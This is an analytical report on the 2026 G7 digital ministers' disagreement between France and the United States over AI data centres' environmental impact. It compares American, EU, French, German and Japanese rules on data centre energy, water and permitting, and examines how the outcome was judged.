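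President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on 23 July 2025 to put part of this into effect. The order offers loans, grants and tax incentives to projects that include data centres with more than 100 megawatts of new demand, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A site that drew 100 megawatts all year would use about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. Agencies must also speed up permits for these projects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* (2025).

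The order also revoked one that President Biden had signed that January, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Biden's order had offered federal land for AI data centres if developers matched their electricity use with new clean power. Trump kept the offer of land without that condition.

The American and French governments both supported low-carbon power, but for different reasons. In the Action Plan, the White House backed nuclear fission, fusion and advanced geothermal energy, all of which emit very little carbon. A week before the Paris meeting, Kratsios gave a speech on the first anniversary of Trump's nuclear energy orders. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors and had asked in February for low-carbon power for data centres. But the White House valued these sources because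 they are "reliable" and "dispatchable", meaning that operators can run them when they need the power. Gas and coal also meet that standard, and the White House wanted to stop existing power stations from closing early.

### The facts

The administration rejects mainstream climate policy. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office, and ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* reported that his administration "largely rejects" international climate science. Well before American officials opposed climate language in Paris, the White House recommended in the Action Plan that similar language be removed from the guide to AI risks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

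Although it rejected climate policy, the White House acknowledged in the same plan that AI was adding to the pressure on the grid. In February 2026, days before the G7 talks began, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, presented the "enormous energy and material demands" of AI infrastructure as a financing problem for poorer countries.

The closest the United States has come to denying AI's environmental impact is the proposed NEPA exemption, which is based on the assumption that much data centre work has no significant effect on the environment. That assumption concerns particular kinds of work and has little bearing on the industry's total footprint. The United States also signed the Paris declaration, which states that digital technology consumes more and more energy and natural resources.

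The disagreement was probably more about why the numbers matter than about whether they are right. According to Herrero, the European Environment Agency warned in May that the expansion of AI was "a growing challenge to achieving climate neutrality". An American official could accept every figure behind that warning and still reject it, because the United States no longer shares that goal. The administration's doubts about climate science are well documented, but the claim that it disputed AI's environmental effects in the talks is only an inference.

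### The remedy

The evidence that Washington opposes limits on data centres is much stronger, because it was removing such limits at home. EFE's report in Swissinfo states as fact that the United States opposes environmental constraints on building data centres, and that Le Hénanff avoided the subject at her press conference. According to Boursorama, she did say it was "very ambitious" to imagine very precise and strong action by the United States.

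It is less clear whether the United States opposed reporting duties. The French account that Washington would not discuss regulating "industry players" suggests that it did, but it had already accepted voluntary reporting in the Toronto work plan. Fox News (2025) reported that Kratsios warned G7 ministers in Montréal against "undue regulatory burdens", but also told them that complete deregulation would fail because people have to trust AI before they will use it. A modest duty to publish electricity and water use could fit that view, and he does not seem to have publicly called such a duty an undue burden.

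Opposition to rules also can't fully explain the quarrel over the title, since a title imposes no duties on anyone. Kratsios's New Delhi speech may help explain it. He called climate one of several "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy and central control. Someone who believes this will worry about how regulators might later use the phrase "environmental impact". The worry has some basis, because diplomats do reuse agreed language.

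### The forum

In the same speech, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance "must be local" and warned other countries against joining international efforts that are purely symbolic or that sacrifice national self-determination. The White House had complained in the Action Plan that too many of the AI frameworks proposed by the G7, the UN, the OECD and others promoted "burdensome regulations". The Action Plan also quoted Vance's warning at the Paris summit against "paralyzing" the technology with onerous rules.

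This objection is the best documented of the three, but the United States has still supported some joint statements. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where Kratsios gave his speech. In September 2026, it hosted technology ministers from the G20, a larger group that includes all the G7 countries, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where they agreed on a joint statement. In the G20 (2026) text, ministers call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies. They plan to draw on the "Carolina Principles" when they write their own rules, and to share some information voluntarily.

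The Chapel Hill statement is a useful guide to Washington's preferences. It covers copyright, supply chains, technical standards and job training, but does not mention AI's energy use or environmental impact. In the only passage close to the subject, ministers list "overly burdensome permitting processes" among the obstacles to trade and investment that they want to address.

By May 2026, France was asking for shared methods of measurement and a place to discuss them, a request fairly similar in form to the voluntary principles the United States had accepted from other hosts. A general dislike of global governance therefore doesn't explain the American objection. The United States most likely objected because of both the forum and the regulation that could follow. A G7 text that named environmental impact as a problem would have given European regulators, and perhaps American campaigners,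 an American endorsement to cite when they asked for rules on data centres. American documents support each part of this explanation, but the combination is an inference.

American negotiators may simply have been following standing instructions to keep climate-related language out of any text, without thinking much about data centres.

### The case against the French proposal

American officials have not publicly detailed their objections to the Paris text, but their other documents contain most of a case against it. The case has three main arguments.

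When a region is short of electricity, there is a good argument for building power stations and lines rather than restricting data centres. The new supply lets data centres, factories and households all have the electricity they want. Restrictions leave the shortage in place for everyone else, and may just move the computing to a country with a dirtier grid.

Two power stations can solve the same electricity shortage and have very different effects on the environment. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. An efficient gas plant that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would release about 3.5 million tonnes a year to supply it, while a nuclear plant would emit very little. New power stations also do not replenish aquifers, and some kinds use more water themselves. Experts quoted in Down To Earth's *Trump administration’s grand AI action plan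 threatens water & energy security* (2025) warned that the plan could make both problems worse.

New supply also takes time to build while equipment is scarce. In the Action Plan, the White House itself proposed exploring ways to help large customers manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. The energy ministers had agreed on a similar demand-side measure in Toronto.

**Companies pay for electricity, so they already have a reason to save it without diplomatic pressure.** Suppose a data centre's computers draw 100 megawatts and better cooling reduces its PUE (total power divided by computing power) from 1.3 to 1.2. That saves 10 megawatts, or about $6 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. The energy needed for a given AI task has also fallen steeply, largely without government targets.

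This works only for costs that the company pays. Water is often cheap even where it is scarce, and most American data centres pay nothing for the carbon dioxide that their power stations emit. Companies do pay for electricity, but their incentive to save it is limited because their equipment costs far more. The French Académie des technologies estimates that $50 billion buys a million AI chips with their supporting equipment, which use about 10 terawatt-hours a year. At the same price, that electricity costs $700 million a year. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for a month wastes more than $800 million of its value. A company in that position will usually take the power it can get soonest, clean or not, even if it costs more.

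**Environmental rules would slow a strategic industry.** The same calculation shows why AI companies hate waiting for permits. The White House also cites competition with China, which G7 rules would not bind. In New Delhi, Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks was held back for decades by fear. The argument about delay is probably the strongest of the three against restrictions such as a moratorium or a long environmental review. The nuclear comparison is also awkward for environmentalists, because the countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal and gas instead.

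The objection is much weaker against what France wanted by May. A company can publish its electricity and water use without delaying construction, and it already has most of the numbers from its utility bills. Measuring impacts over the whole life of the equipment would take more work, but it could be done while the data centre was running. Kratsios himself calls a lack of public trust one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and keeping water use secret makes it harder to earn the trust of people who share the supply.

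The United States would presumably answer that measurement leads to limits. There is some support for this, as the European Union often starts with disclosure before setting limits. But the G7 works by consensus, so the United States could have accepted a common method of measurement and still blocked any limits that France proposed later. It would have had less control over how other governments used the method in their own laws.

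### What the technology industry asked for

Jason Oxman of ITI, the American trade association, hoped the ministers would regulate only where necessary. According to Boursorama, he also told AFP on the eve of the meeting that it was impossible to predict exactly what they would agree on. That suggests ITI was not certain Washington would get its way, though Oxman may only have been trying to be polite.

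ITI was the only American association among the nine behind TECH7 (2026), the industry's joint declaration of 28 May. The others included AFNUM and Numeum from France, Bitkom from Germany, techUK and the European body DIGITALEUROPE. The nine associations asked G7 governments to support investment in data centres and to "simplify permitting processes and ensure efficient access to energy and other resources". They made no recommendation about using those resources efficiently, and they mentioned the climate mainly as something that computers and satellites can help to model and monitor.

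The associations also discussed regulatory fragmentation at length, which was France's main economic argument for common environmental standards. They wanted G7 countries to harmonise their rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. They did not ask for a single method for reporting energy and water use, although the same reasoning could support one. They may have feared that a common method would be easier to make mandatory.

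Industry associations on both sides of the Atlantic wanted much the same thing as the White House on permits and energy, so the dispute was not simply between American and European companies. There is no public evidence that ITI or any other association asked the American delegation to reject the phrase "environmental impact".

### Electricity bills

The White House could treat the environment as a foreign obsession, but not electricity bills. In March 2026, while G7 officials were negotiating, Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A ratepayer is anyone who pays an electricity bill. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* described the pledge as an effort "to quell blowback on data centers".

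Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power supply for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades those sites need. They also agreed to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them, whether or not they use the electricity.

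That last promise is meant to protect a utility's other customers if a company leaves early. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and a substation for one data centre and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. If the company leaves after six, $480 million is still unpaid, and the utility will probably try to collect it from its other customers. Under the pledge, the company should keep paying.

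In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), Trump wrote that the companies "guarantee" that their data centres will not raise household electricity costs. The pledge is not binding, however, and Inside Climate News reported that utilities and regulators would have to carry it out. Some utilities joined in July. One of them, Oklahoma Gas & Electric, pointed to its proposed "large-load tariff", a separate price schedule for very large customers, according to the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026). Whether the pledge protects households therefore depends largely on the details of such tariffs and on the state officials who review them.

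The pledge came eight months before the midterm elections. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican due to face voters that November, as saying that it "solves the problem the people were worried about". It also quotes Kratsios as saying that American leadership in AI should never leave people unable to pay their electricity bills.

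With the pledge, the administration accepted that data centres can impose costs on other people and that the companies should cover them. France's argument about "negative externalities" was similar, but the White House counted only the costs that appear on a bill. A company could keep the pledge by running gas turbines next to its data centre, which might not raise its neighbours' bills but would expose them to exhaust. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed the pledge. FedScoop published a photograph, taken almost a year before xAI signed, of gas turbines at an xAI data centre in Memphis.

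### States, critics and the talks of November 2026

Republicans also disagreed about who should make the rules. In December 2025, Trump announced a "One Rule" executive order to replace the states' separate AI rules with a single national framework. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had objected the month before that taking away the states' power would stop them from protecting people against "data center intrusions on power/water resources", Fox News reported. He called the idea a subsidy to large technology companies.

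DeSantis's complaint shows a weakness in the American argument about the forum. Two months after Trump's announcement, Kratsios told foreign governments that AI governance had to be local, while his administration wanted to stop the fifty states from governing it locally. In the Action Plan, the White House had already advised federal agencies to limit some AI funding to states whose rules might make that funding less effective, although it also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". The administration could consistently defend the view that national governments should decide, rather than states or international bodies, but it would have to drop the claim that governance must be local.

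When Kratsios testified about the Action Plan before a House committee on 14 January 2026, Democrats criticised the administration's campaign against AI regulation both in the states and abroad, according to *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026). So the American delegation went into the G7 talks the following month with a position that Democrats and at least one prominent Republican governor disputed at home.

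Some of the companies were also willing to discuss the subject. On 6 November, Euronews' *Les géants de la tech et les ONG écologistes élaborent des règles* (2026) reported that several of the largest technology groups were working with environmental organisations on rules for American data centres, in response to concerns about the centres' effects on local communities. Rules agreed in private talks are presumably voluntary, so companies may prefer them to laws.

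## What do the other G7 members do about data centres at home?

Several G7 members besides the United States wanted data centres built quickly. The European Union aims to triple its data centre capacity, and two days after the Paris meeting the Japanese technology investor SoftBank promised to spend up to €75 billion on data centres in France. The members differ more in what they ask of operators. EU countries and Japan make large data centres report their energy use, and the EU plans to publish grades for them from 2027. Britain and Canada seem to rely on studies and guidance, judging by the list of measures France compiled for the G7.

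### Thirty-two practices

That list is the G7 overview of practices on resource efficiency, one of the French papers that the ministers noted in the declaration. France collected the entries in a survey that ran from 20 March to 17 April 2026 and ended five days before the officials' April meeting in Paris. The overview prints the year as 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake.

Ten of the 32 entries apply throughout the EU, so they count for France, Germany and Italy. The table treats an entry as binding if France's description of it includes a duty, such as mandatory reporting or a minimum collection rate for old devices.

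| Member | Entries that cover it | Binding entries |
|---|---|---|
| France | 21 | 7 |
| Germany | 12 | 6 |
| Italy | 12 | 6 |
| United States | 4 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |

France leads partly because of who wrote the list. Thirteen entries name France separately, and they include public awareness campaigns and a "non-binding trajectory" for the sector's use of resources. The binding entries in the last column are harder to dismiss. All seven are EU or French rules, and Japan is the only G7 member outside the EU that shares one. Five cover data centres, and the other two cover phones and similar devices.

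None of the American entries comes from the federal government. Two describe academic software that measures and reduces the energy chips use for AI, and they may well be the same project listed twice. The others are Nvidia's carbon footprints for its products and Salesforce's efforts to use smaller models, an entry it shares with the French companies Mistral and OVHcloud. The federal government does relevant work, such as the Berkeley Lab's estimate of data centres' electricity use, but either it didn't submit such examples or France left them out.

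Canada's only entry is a set of best-practice guides for operators. The British entries are all studies. One compares the electricity needed for the same task with and without a data centre, which is useful because a data centre may replace less efficient computers elsewhere, but the study doesn't impose any requirements.

### What operators report in the EU

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, water use, renewable power and heat reuse every year. Reports are due by 15 May and usually cover the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The threshold is low enough to include fairly small sites, while SoftBank's French project would be ten thousand times that size.

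Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*, which describes the plans for a rating scheme, reports that only about a third of operators had submitted all the required data.

The public also can't see what individual data centres report. In December 2023 the European Commission circulated draft rules under which it would publish the data in aggregate. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then proposed an article making all information on individual sites confidential. The Commission added it almost word for word to the final text in March 2024, as Schmidt and Joyner found in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (2026). Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the article may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The secrecy had led to a legal challenge by September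 2026, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026).

Operators can reasonably argue that competitors can infer something about a site's capacity from its electricity use. But a town deciding whether it has enough water for a second data centre needs to know how much the first one uses.

France's overview says the European and Japanese rules include "public disclosure obligations", which gives the EU too much credit. EU authorities already collect data on the impact of individual sites, but they keep most of it confidential. This also weakens France's request that the G7 support more open data on digital technology's impact.

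### From labels to limits

On 21 September 2026 the Commission announced a rating scheme that would give each reporting data centre a public electronic label, like the energy labels on household appliances. The label grades two ratios from A to G. A PUE of 1.15 or less gets an A, and anything above 1.9 gets a G. For water, a WUE of 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour or less gets an A, and anything above 1.0 gets a G. A data centre with a PUE of 1.3 and a WUE of 1.5 would miss an A for energy and get the worst grade for water. Showing both grades helps because improving one can worsen the other.

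The scheme sets no limit on consumption and does not publish a site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek report on the decision. The label does not account for size, so two sites with a PUE of 1.15 both get an A, even if one draws 1 megawatt and the other 500.

The Commission tightened some parts of the scheme and loosened others between its March and July drafts, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Operators will have to count river water and groundwater as well as drinking water, so some water grades will get worse. But claiming renewable power will be easier, because the basic indicator accepts certificates from a connected electricity market without matching the hours. A French data centre could therefore count Spanish solar power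 generated at noon towards the electricity it uses at midnight. The label shows a stricter indicator, for new power plants, separately.

The Commission also added nuclear power, which the March draft had left out. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, had asked for this in a letter of 12 May, according to Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres*. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) calls the addition the main change in the final version. The change suits France, which has many reactors.

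The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object to the scheme. In *Write to MEPs* (2026), WeMove Europe urged members of the Parliament to object by 9 November, citing the confidentiality clause. If neither blocked it, the first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

The European Commission presents minimum standards for data centres as the third step, after reporting and rating, Mondaq notes. The Commission is consulting on performance requirements until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The standards would cover energy, water, heat reuse and services to the grid at new or refurbished sites. An American official who feared that measurement leads to limits could cite this sequence as a clear example.

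The limits may still prove weak. On 26 November, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft that would leave new environmental commitments voluntary.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, five days after the Paris meeting, the Commission proposed a law to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. This would take about €200 billion, most of it private money, according to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026). The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes "acceleration zones" where developers would get permits more easily.

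Like the White House, the European proposal offers faster development, but it attaches more conditions. Projects that meet sustainability criteria would get simpler permits and priority for grid connections. The Commission intends to use the new ratings in its sustainability assessments under the act, so a poor grade could eventually delay an operator's projects. Trump, by contrast, had dropped the clean-power condition for building on federal land.

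The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the act, and water suppliers want changes. EurEau's *EU data centre growth must not put local drinking water supplies* (2026) welcomes the Commission's recognition of the pressure on water but warns that the effects are very local and that projected water use can differ from actual use. In its overview for the G7, France describes the act mainly as a way to attach energy, water and reuse requirements to data centre expansion.

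### Germany, Italy and Japan

Germany went further than the EU with its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. As passed, the law set a maximum PUE of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026 and required them to pass on at least 10% of their energy for reuse, mostly as heat. Older sites had to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the law back to what the EU requires, so Germany may not enforce these thresholds.

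France's overview leaves out this law. Besides the EU-wide rules, it lists German research funding and an expert committee whose subjects include carbon pricing for data centres and independent audits. A committee can recommend such measures, but the government doesn't have to adopt them.

Japan requires operators to report energy use but not water. The same entry in the overview also covers Italy and "EU countries" and includes a maximum PUE of 1.3 for new data centres, but it is unclear which of them applies it. EU law does not yet require any minimum performance, so the limit can't be EU-wide and is most likely Japan's. One of Japan's other two entries is about companies sharing data on products' carbon footprints, and the other is about networks that save power by carrying data as light.

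Italy has contributed a supercomputer design that uses warm water for cooling and, with France, rules that favour refurbished equipment in public purchasing.

### What these governments wanted from the G7

These rules give some idea of what each government could easily have accepted in Paris. Germany and Italy already had to collect energy and water data from operators, so a common method would have required little change from them. Japan would have had to add water data to its requirements. Britain and Canada would have started from voluntary measures, although Britain had already endorsed a far more demanding text when it joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI.

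In their published remarks, French officials named only the United States as an opponent of the environmental language. They did not say whether Germany, Italy, Japan, Canada or Britain actively supported France or stayed out of the argument.

The European Commission took a public position a week before the meeting. Its spokesperson Paula Pinho wanted the growth of AI and data centres to align "with our climate and sustainability objectives", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says development of AI, cloud computing and digital infrastructures*. She was responding to Grudler's letter about the EU label, not describing a position in the G7.

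### France's own rules

France has the longest list of domestic rules. A 2019 decree on service-sector buildings, the *décret tertiaire*, requires them to cut energy use by 40% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Data centres can instead meet a minimum efficiency standard based on PUE. Since a decree of December 2025, those above 1 megawatt must also reuse their waste heat, unless a cost-benefit analysis shows this isn't feasible. Senator Patrick Chaize describes this requirement in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques* (2026).

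French data centres also pay a reduced electricity tax of €10 per megawatt-hour on what they use above 1 gigawatt-hour. From 1 January 2027 they are due to get this rate only if they meet targets for electricity, water and heat reuse. The government had not yet published the decree with those targets when Chaize wrote in February 2026, but he expected it very soon.

Chaize argued against new rules by pointing to the existing ones. A bill before the Senate would have added a special charge on cooling water. The largest user takes 173,476 cubic metres a year, about a quarter of what all French data centres use, and would have paid only €3,469. Chaize's committee rejected the bill on 25 February. The full Senate then passed a version of it, which reached the lower house on 26 March, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’implantation des centres de données*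 (2026).

### "Plug Baby Plug"

While the French government was asking the Americans to discuss the environmental impact of digital technology, Le Hénanff's advisers were helping the French industry draft proposals for looser rules. The government had set up a working group, the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages, led by a representative of the telecoms company Iliad and another from the trade association France Datacenter. It met three times between 3 March and 7 April, with staff from the offices of Le Hénanff and the energy minister. In May the group published *Plug Baby Plug* (2026), a set of 19 proposals. The title is a slogan President Macron used in reply to Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

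| French rule | What it does | What the working group proposed |
|---|---|---|
| *Décret tertiaire* | Requires cuts in energy use | Take data centres out of it |
| Reduced electricity tax | €10 per megawatt-hour, with environmental conditions from 2027 | €3, the rate for other electricity-intensive industries |
| Environmental assessment | Examines a project's effects before approval | Let the energy minister exempt certain major projects |
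| Rules on backup generators | Require permits and emissions monitoring | Less monitoring for generators that rarely run |
| Court challenges | Let opponents contest a project | Filter out abusive cases, remove a level of court or shorten deadlines |

The industry has a good argument about the *décret tertiaire*, which measures energy use per square metre. Suppose a data centre of 2,000 square metres uses 20 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 10,000 per square metre. If the operator installs AI servers that triple the site's electricity use, the figure rises to 30,000. Putting the same servers in a building three times as large would keep the figure at 10,000, but the site would use just as much electricity and take up more land. Government departments disagreed about the exemption, and officials thought it more practical to adjust the thresholds. The working group itself listed public perception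 of an environmental retreat among the risks.

A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so the tax cut would lower its annual tax bill from about €8.8 million to €2.6 million. The working group complained that data centres are the only sector whose reduced rate comes with environmental conditions.

France's proposed exemption from environmental assessment most resembles American policy. The White House wants similar exemptions under NEPA, a US environmental law. The French version is narrower because it would cover only a small number of projects, and developers would still have to publish an analysis of the main effects and any measures to compensate for them.

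Most of this was still only proposed, but the government had already acted on some of it. A decree of 21 April, the day before G7 digital officials met in Paris, removed one level of court for challenges to certain strategic projects. In EU negotiations, France was also trying to exempt some emergency generators from part of the law on industrial emissions. A bill on economic simplification would let large data centres qualify as projects of "major national interest". Chaize supported this status, which can exempt projects from rules protecting certain species and give them priority for a grid connection.

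SoftBank plans to build 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in France, starting with 3.1 gigawatts in the north for about €45 billion, according to *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his February report, Chaize put France's total capacity at 715 megawatts and thought that projects under way could bring it to 2.3 gigawatts by 2035. SoftBank's 5 gigawatts would be more than twice that. Macron boasted that such projects would make France "by far the leading country hosting data centres" in Europe.

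France and the United States argued over the words "environmental impact", but in practice both wanted large data centres and fewer delays. France kept more duties to report, save energy and reuse heat, although its own working group wanted to remove one of the strictest.

### The French reply

France defends its data centres by arguing that they do less harm there than almost anywhere else, because about 95% of French electricity is low-carbon. On this view, attracting data centres is itself an environmental policy. More than half of the electricity behind French people's digital activity is used abroad, generally on dirtier grids, and the working group warns that this share could reach two thirds. The group also cites the grid operator RTE, which believes France has entered a period of surplus generating capacity.

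If SoftBank's 5 gigawatts ran all year, they would use about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly a tenth of what mainland France uses now. Generating that electricity would emit 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on a grid that emits 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 17.5 million tonnes on one that emits 400 grams.

France can claim the difference as a saving only if someone would otherwise have built the same data centres on the dirtier grid. If the data centres are additional, they raise emissions by 1.8 million tonnes. The surplus electricity also has other uses. France exports much of it, which lets its neighbours burn less gas and coal, and the country will need more for electric cars and heating. The Shift Project's *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2025) concludes that the sector cannot meet its 2030 decarbonisation targets on its current trajectory.

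How long the surplus lasts depends on how many projects go ahead. In November 2025 more than 170 industrial projects in France had contracts for grid connections totalling over 30 gigawatts, but the working group expects that many will never be built. Similar caution applies to the warning in *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) that Europe's planned data centres could increase electricity use tenfold, since some of those may not be built either.

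Low-carbon power also doesn't reduce the metals used in servers or the waste they become, and France had asked the G7 to count both. Still, the argument about electricity is strong for AI, because running the machines causes most of the damage. France's low-carbon power gives it a commercial interest in common measurement, since investors who compared data centres by their carbon emissions would have another reason to choose France. Both the environmental and the commercial motive appear in the title of the Sénat's September report, which calls AI's footprint a challenge for the planet and an opportunity for France and Europe.

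## How was the outcome judged, and what did the G7 do next?

AFP and Agence Europe thought the environmental result in Paris was modest, while Le Hénanff called it "a huge step". The following months provide a little evidence about which view was right, because France held the presidency until the end of December and could have built on the text. By early December, the digital ministers had held one more formal meeting, on AI security and the protection of young people online.

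### The press

In its French report, carried by Boursorama, AFP called the result a "timide reconnaissance" (timid recognition) of AI's energy impact. In the English version, carried by CP24, it wrote that the ministers "only nodded to" that impact. AFP judged the result this way mainly because the declaration treats the subject only as energy consumption. AFP overlooked the declaration's references to natural resources, but "timid" is a fair word for three paragraphs with no figure, target or date.

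Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, judged the declaration "less ambitious" on the sustainability of data centres and blamed American reservations. The comparison seems to be with the section on children, and it is fair, because the ministers supported a set of common principles on children and nothing comparable on resources. It is harder to check whether American reservations were the cause. Le Hénanff is the only official whom either outlet quotes on the dispute, so readers got the French account of why the text was weak.

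The French technology site Clubic (2026) judged the outcome more favourably, reporting that G7 members had officially recognised for the first time that digital technology has a heavy impact on the environment. It presented France's two overviews as the response to the problem but did not mention that the ministers had only noted France's work on them.

Clubic's claim of a "first" is hard to defend. G7 leaders had already written about AI's negative externalities at Kananaskis (G7, 2025), and energy ministers had promised in Toronto to look into the resources AI requires. A narrower claim is easier to defend, since the Paris text covers digital technology in general, while the two 2025 texts were about AI. But the ministers never used the word "environmental" in Paris. Anyone who relied on Clubic would think the United States had accepted the point that, according to French officials, it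 refused.

Environmental groups and researchers who study AI's footprint do not seem to have responded publicly to the declaration, which set no target or deadline for them to criticize or track.

### How big was the "huge step"?

Le Hénanff said the United States had agreed "to recognise that this subject needed to be discussed", which it had not accepted when the talks began. That is compatible with the gloomier French briefing that Herrero had reported two days earlier, because a government can agree to discuss a problem without promising to act on it. The American position may therefore have moved very little in those last two days. Le Hénanff was judging it by its willingness to talk, rather than by the commitment to act that French officials had used as their measure earlier.

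In their declaration, the ministers announced discussions on AI security and on children. On energy and resources, they only called voluntary sharing of knowledge important, and did not write that the subject needs discussion. If the Americans conceded that the G7 should discuss it, they did so in the meetings or by accepting the section as a whole. Nobody promised another meeting on the subject.

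The step also looks small beside what the United States had already signed elsewhere, so "huge" is hard to justify.

Le Hénanff also told reporters that France has its own leverage over data centres, particularly through energy taxation. She presumably meant the reduced electricity tax, which is due to depend on environmental targets from January 2027. France can use it without American consent, but only on data centres in France. If the 715 megawatts of capacity that Senator Chaize counted in February ran at full power all year, they would use about 6 terawatt-hours, a little over 1% of the world total for data centres. The industry working group that Le Hénanff's advisers attended was asking for a lower rate that month.

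On 2 June, four days after the meeting, Le Hénanff answered a friendly question about it in parliament from the deputy Isabelle Rauch. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *G7 numérique*, Rauch listed the meeting's subjects as AI safety, the spread of AI, the protection of minors and the responsibility of large platforms. Her list left out energy and resources, one of the meeting's four priorities, but included platform responsibility, which was not one of them.

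Le Hénanff did not correct the list. She said she would mention only the "strategic" results, and chose the shared vision of open source, the self-assessment tools for businesses and the principles on minors. She also mentioned data centres, but as infrastructure that France must have on its own soil to be sovereign, partly funded by foreign investors.

Rauch had asked about competitiveness, so the omission doesn't prove much. Still, the French government's foreword to the press kit had named growing pressure on natural resources as one reason countries need to cooperate. If the minister had regarded the American concession as one of her main achievements, she would probably have mentioned it.

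### The leaders at Evian

Two weeks later, at the close of the Evian summit, Macron listed nine texts that the leaders had adopted unanimously (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Six are about geopolitical crises, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, migrant smuggling and drug trafficking, so they are unlikely to discuss computing. The other three are closer to the subject, but none mentions AI's energy use or environmental impact.

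The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) covers AI chatbots only as they affect children and young people. The leaders gave ministers until the end of the year to assess progress, whereas the digital declaration's section on energy and resources has no similar deadline.

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) covers energy and AI in separate paragraphs. The leaders were worried about energy because of disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and called for affordable access and "efficient energy systems". They asked officials to examine AI in relation to finance, productivity, jobs and cyberattacks. The statement does not mention the electricity that AI needs.

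The title of that statement calls for "durable" growth, where leaders of large economies used to call for "sustainable" growth. This is a small sign that "durable", which was ambiguous in the digital declaration, may have become a regular substitute for "sustainable" in texts that the United States has to sign.

The third text, the G7 (2026) declaration on critical minerals, is the most revealing about the dispute in Paris. In it, the leaders recognise the importance of efficient design, reuse, repair and remanufacturing for mineral-rich products, and add that a circular economy would help "to mitigate environmental impacts". President Trump and the other leaders adopted this declaration nineteen days after the digital ministers adopted a text that does not contain the phrase "environmental impact".

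The leaders do not mention AI or data centres in the minerals declaration, though they name the digital sector among those that depend on these materials. In practice, the passage covers some of what France had wanted from the digital ministers. Server hard disks, for example, contain rare-earth magnets, so a company that repairs or recycles its servers reduces both demand for new metal and electronic waste.

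The leaders were also surprisingly willing to put duties on companies, given how French officials had described the American position in May. They called extended producer responsibility an effective tool. This policy makes manufacturers responsible for their products after customers discard them. The leaders also mentioned rules on recycled content as one way to encourage recycling, and promised to work towards recycling targets for selected minerals by the end of the year.

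The difference is most likely because recycling reduces dependence on China. The leaders want no more than 60% of their rare earths and permanent magnets to come from a single outside supplier by 2030, and recycled metal helps with that regardless of anyone's views on the environment. *International Summit Governance in the Trump Era* (Tiritilli, 2026), an analysis from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, lists critical minerals among the subjects at Evian that matched Trump's priorities.

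This makes it less likely that American negotiators had instructions to strike out every reference to environmental impact. They evidently could accept the phrase in passing, in a text that served an American interest. That fits the view that in Paris they resisted applying it to digital technology, though different officials negotiated the two texts, and one group may simply have been stricter than the other.

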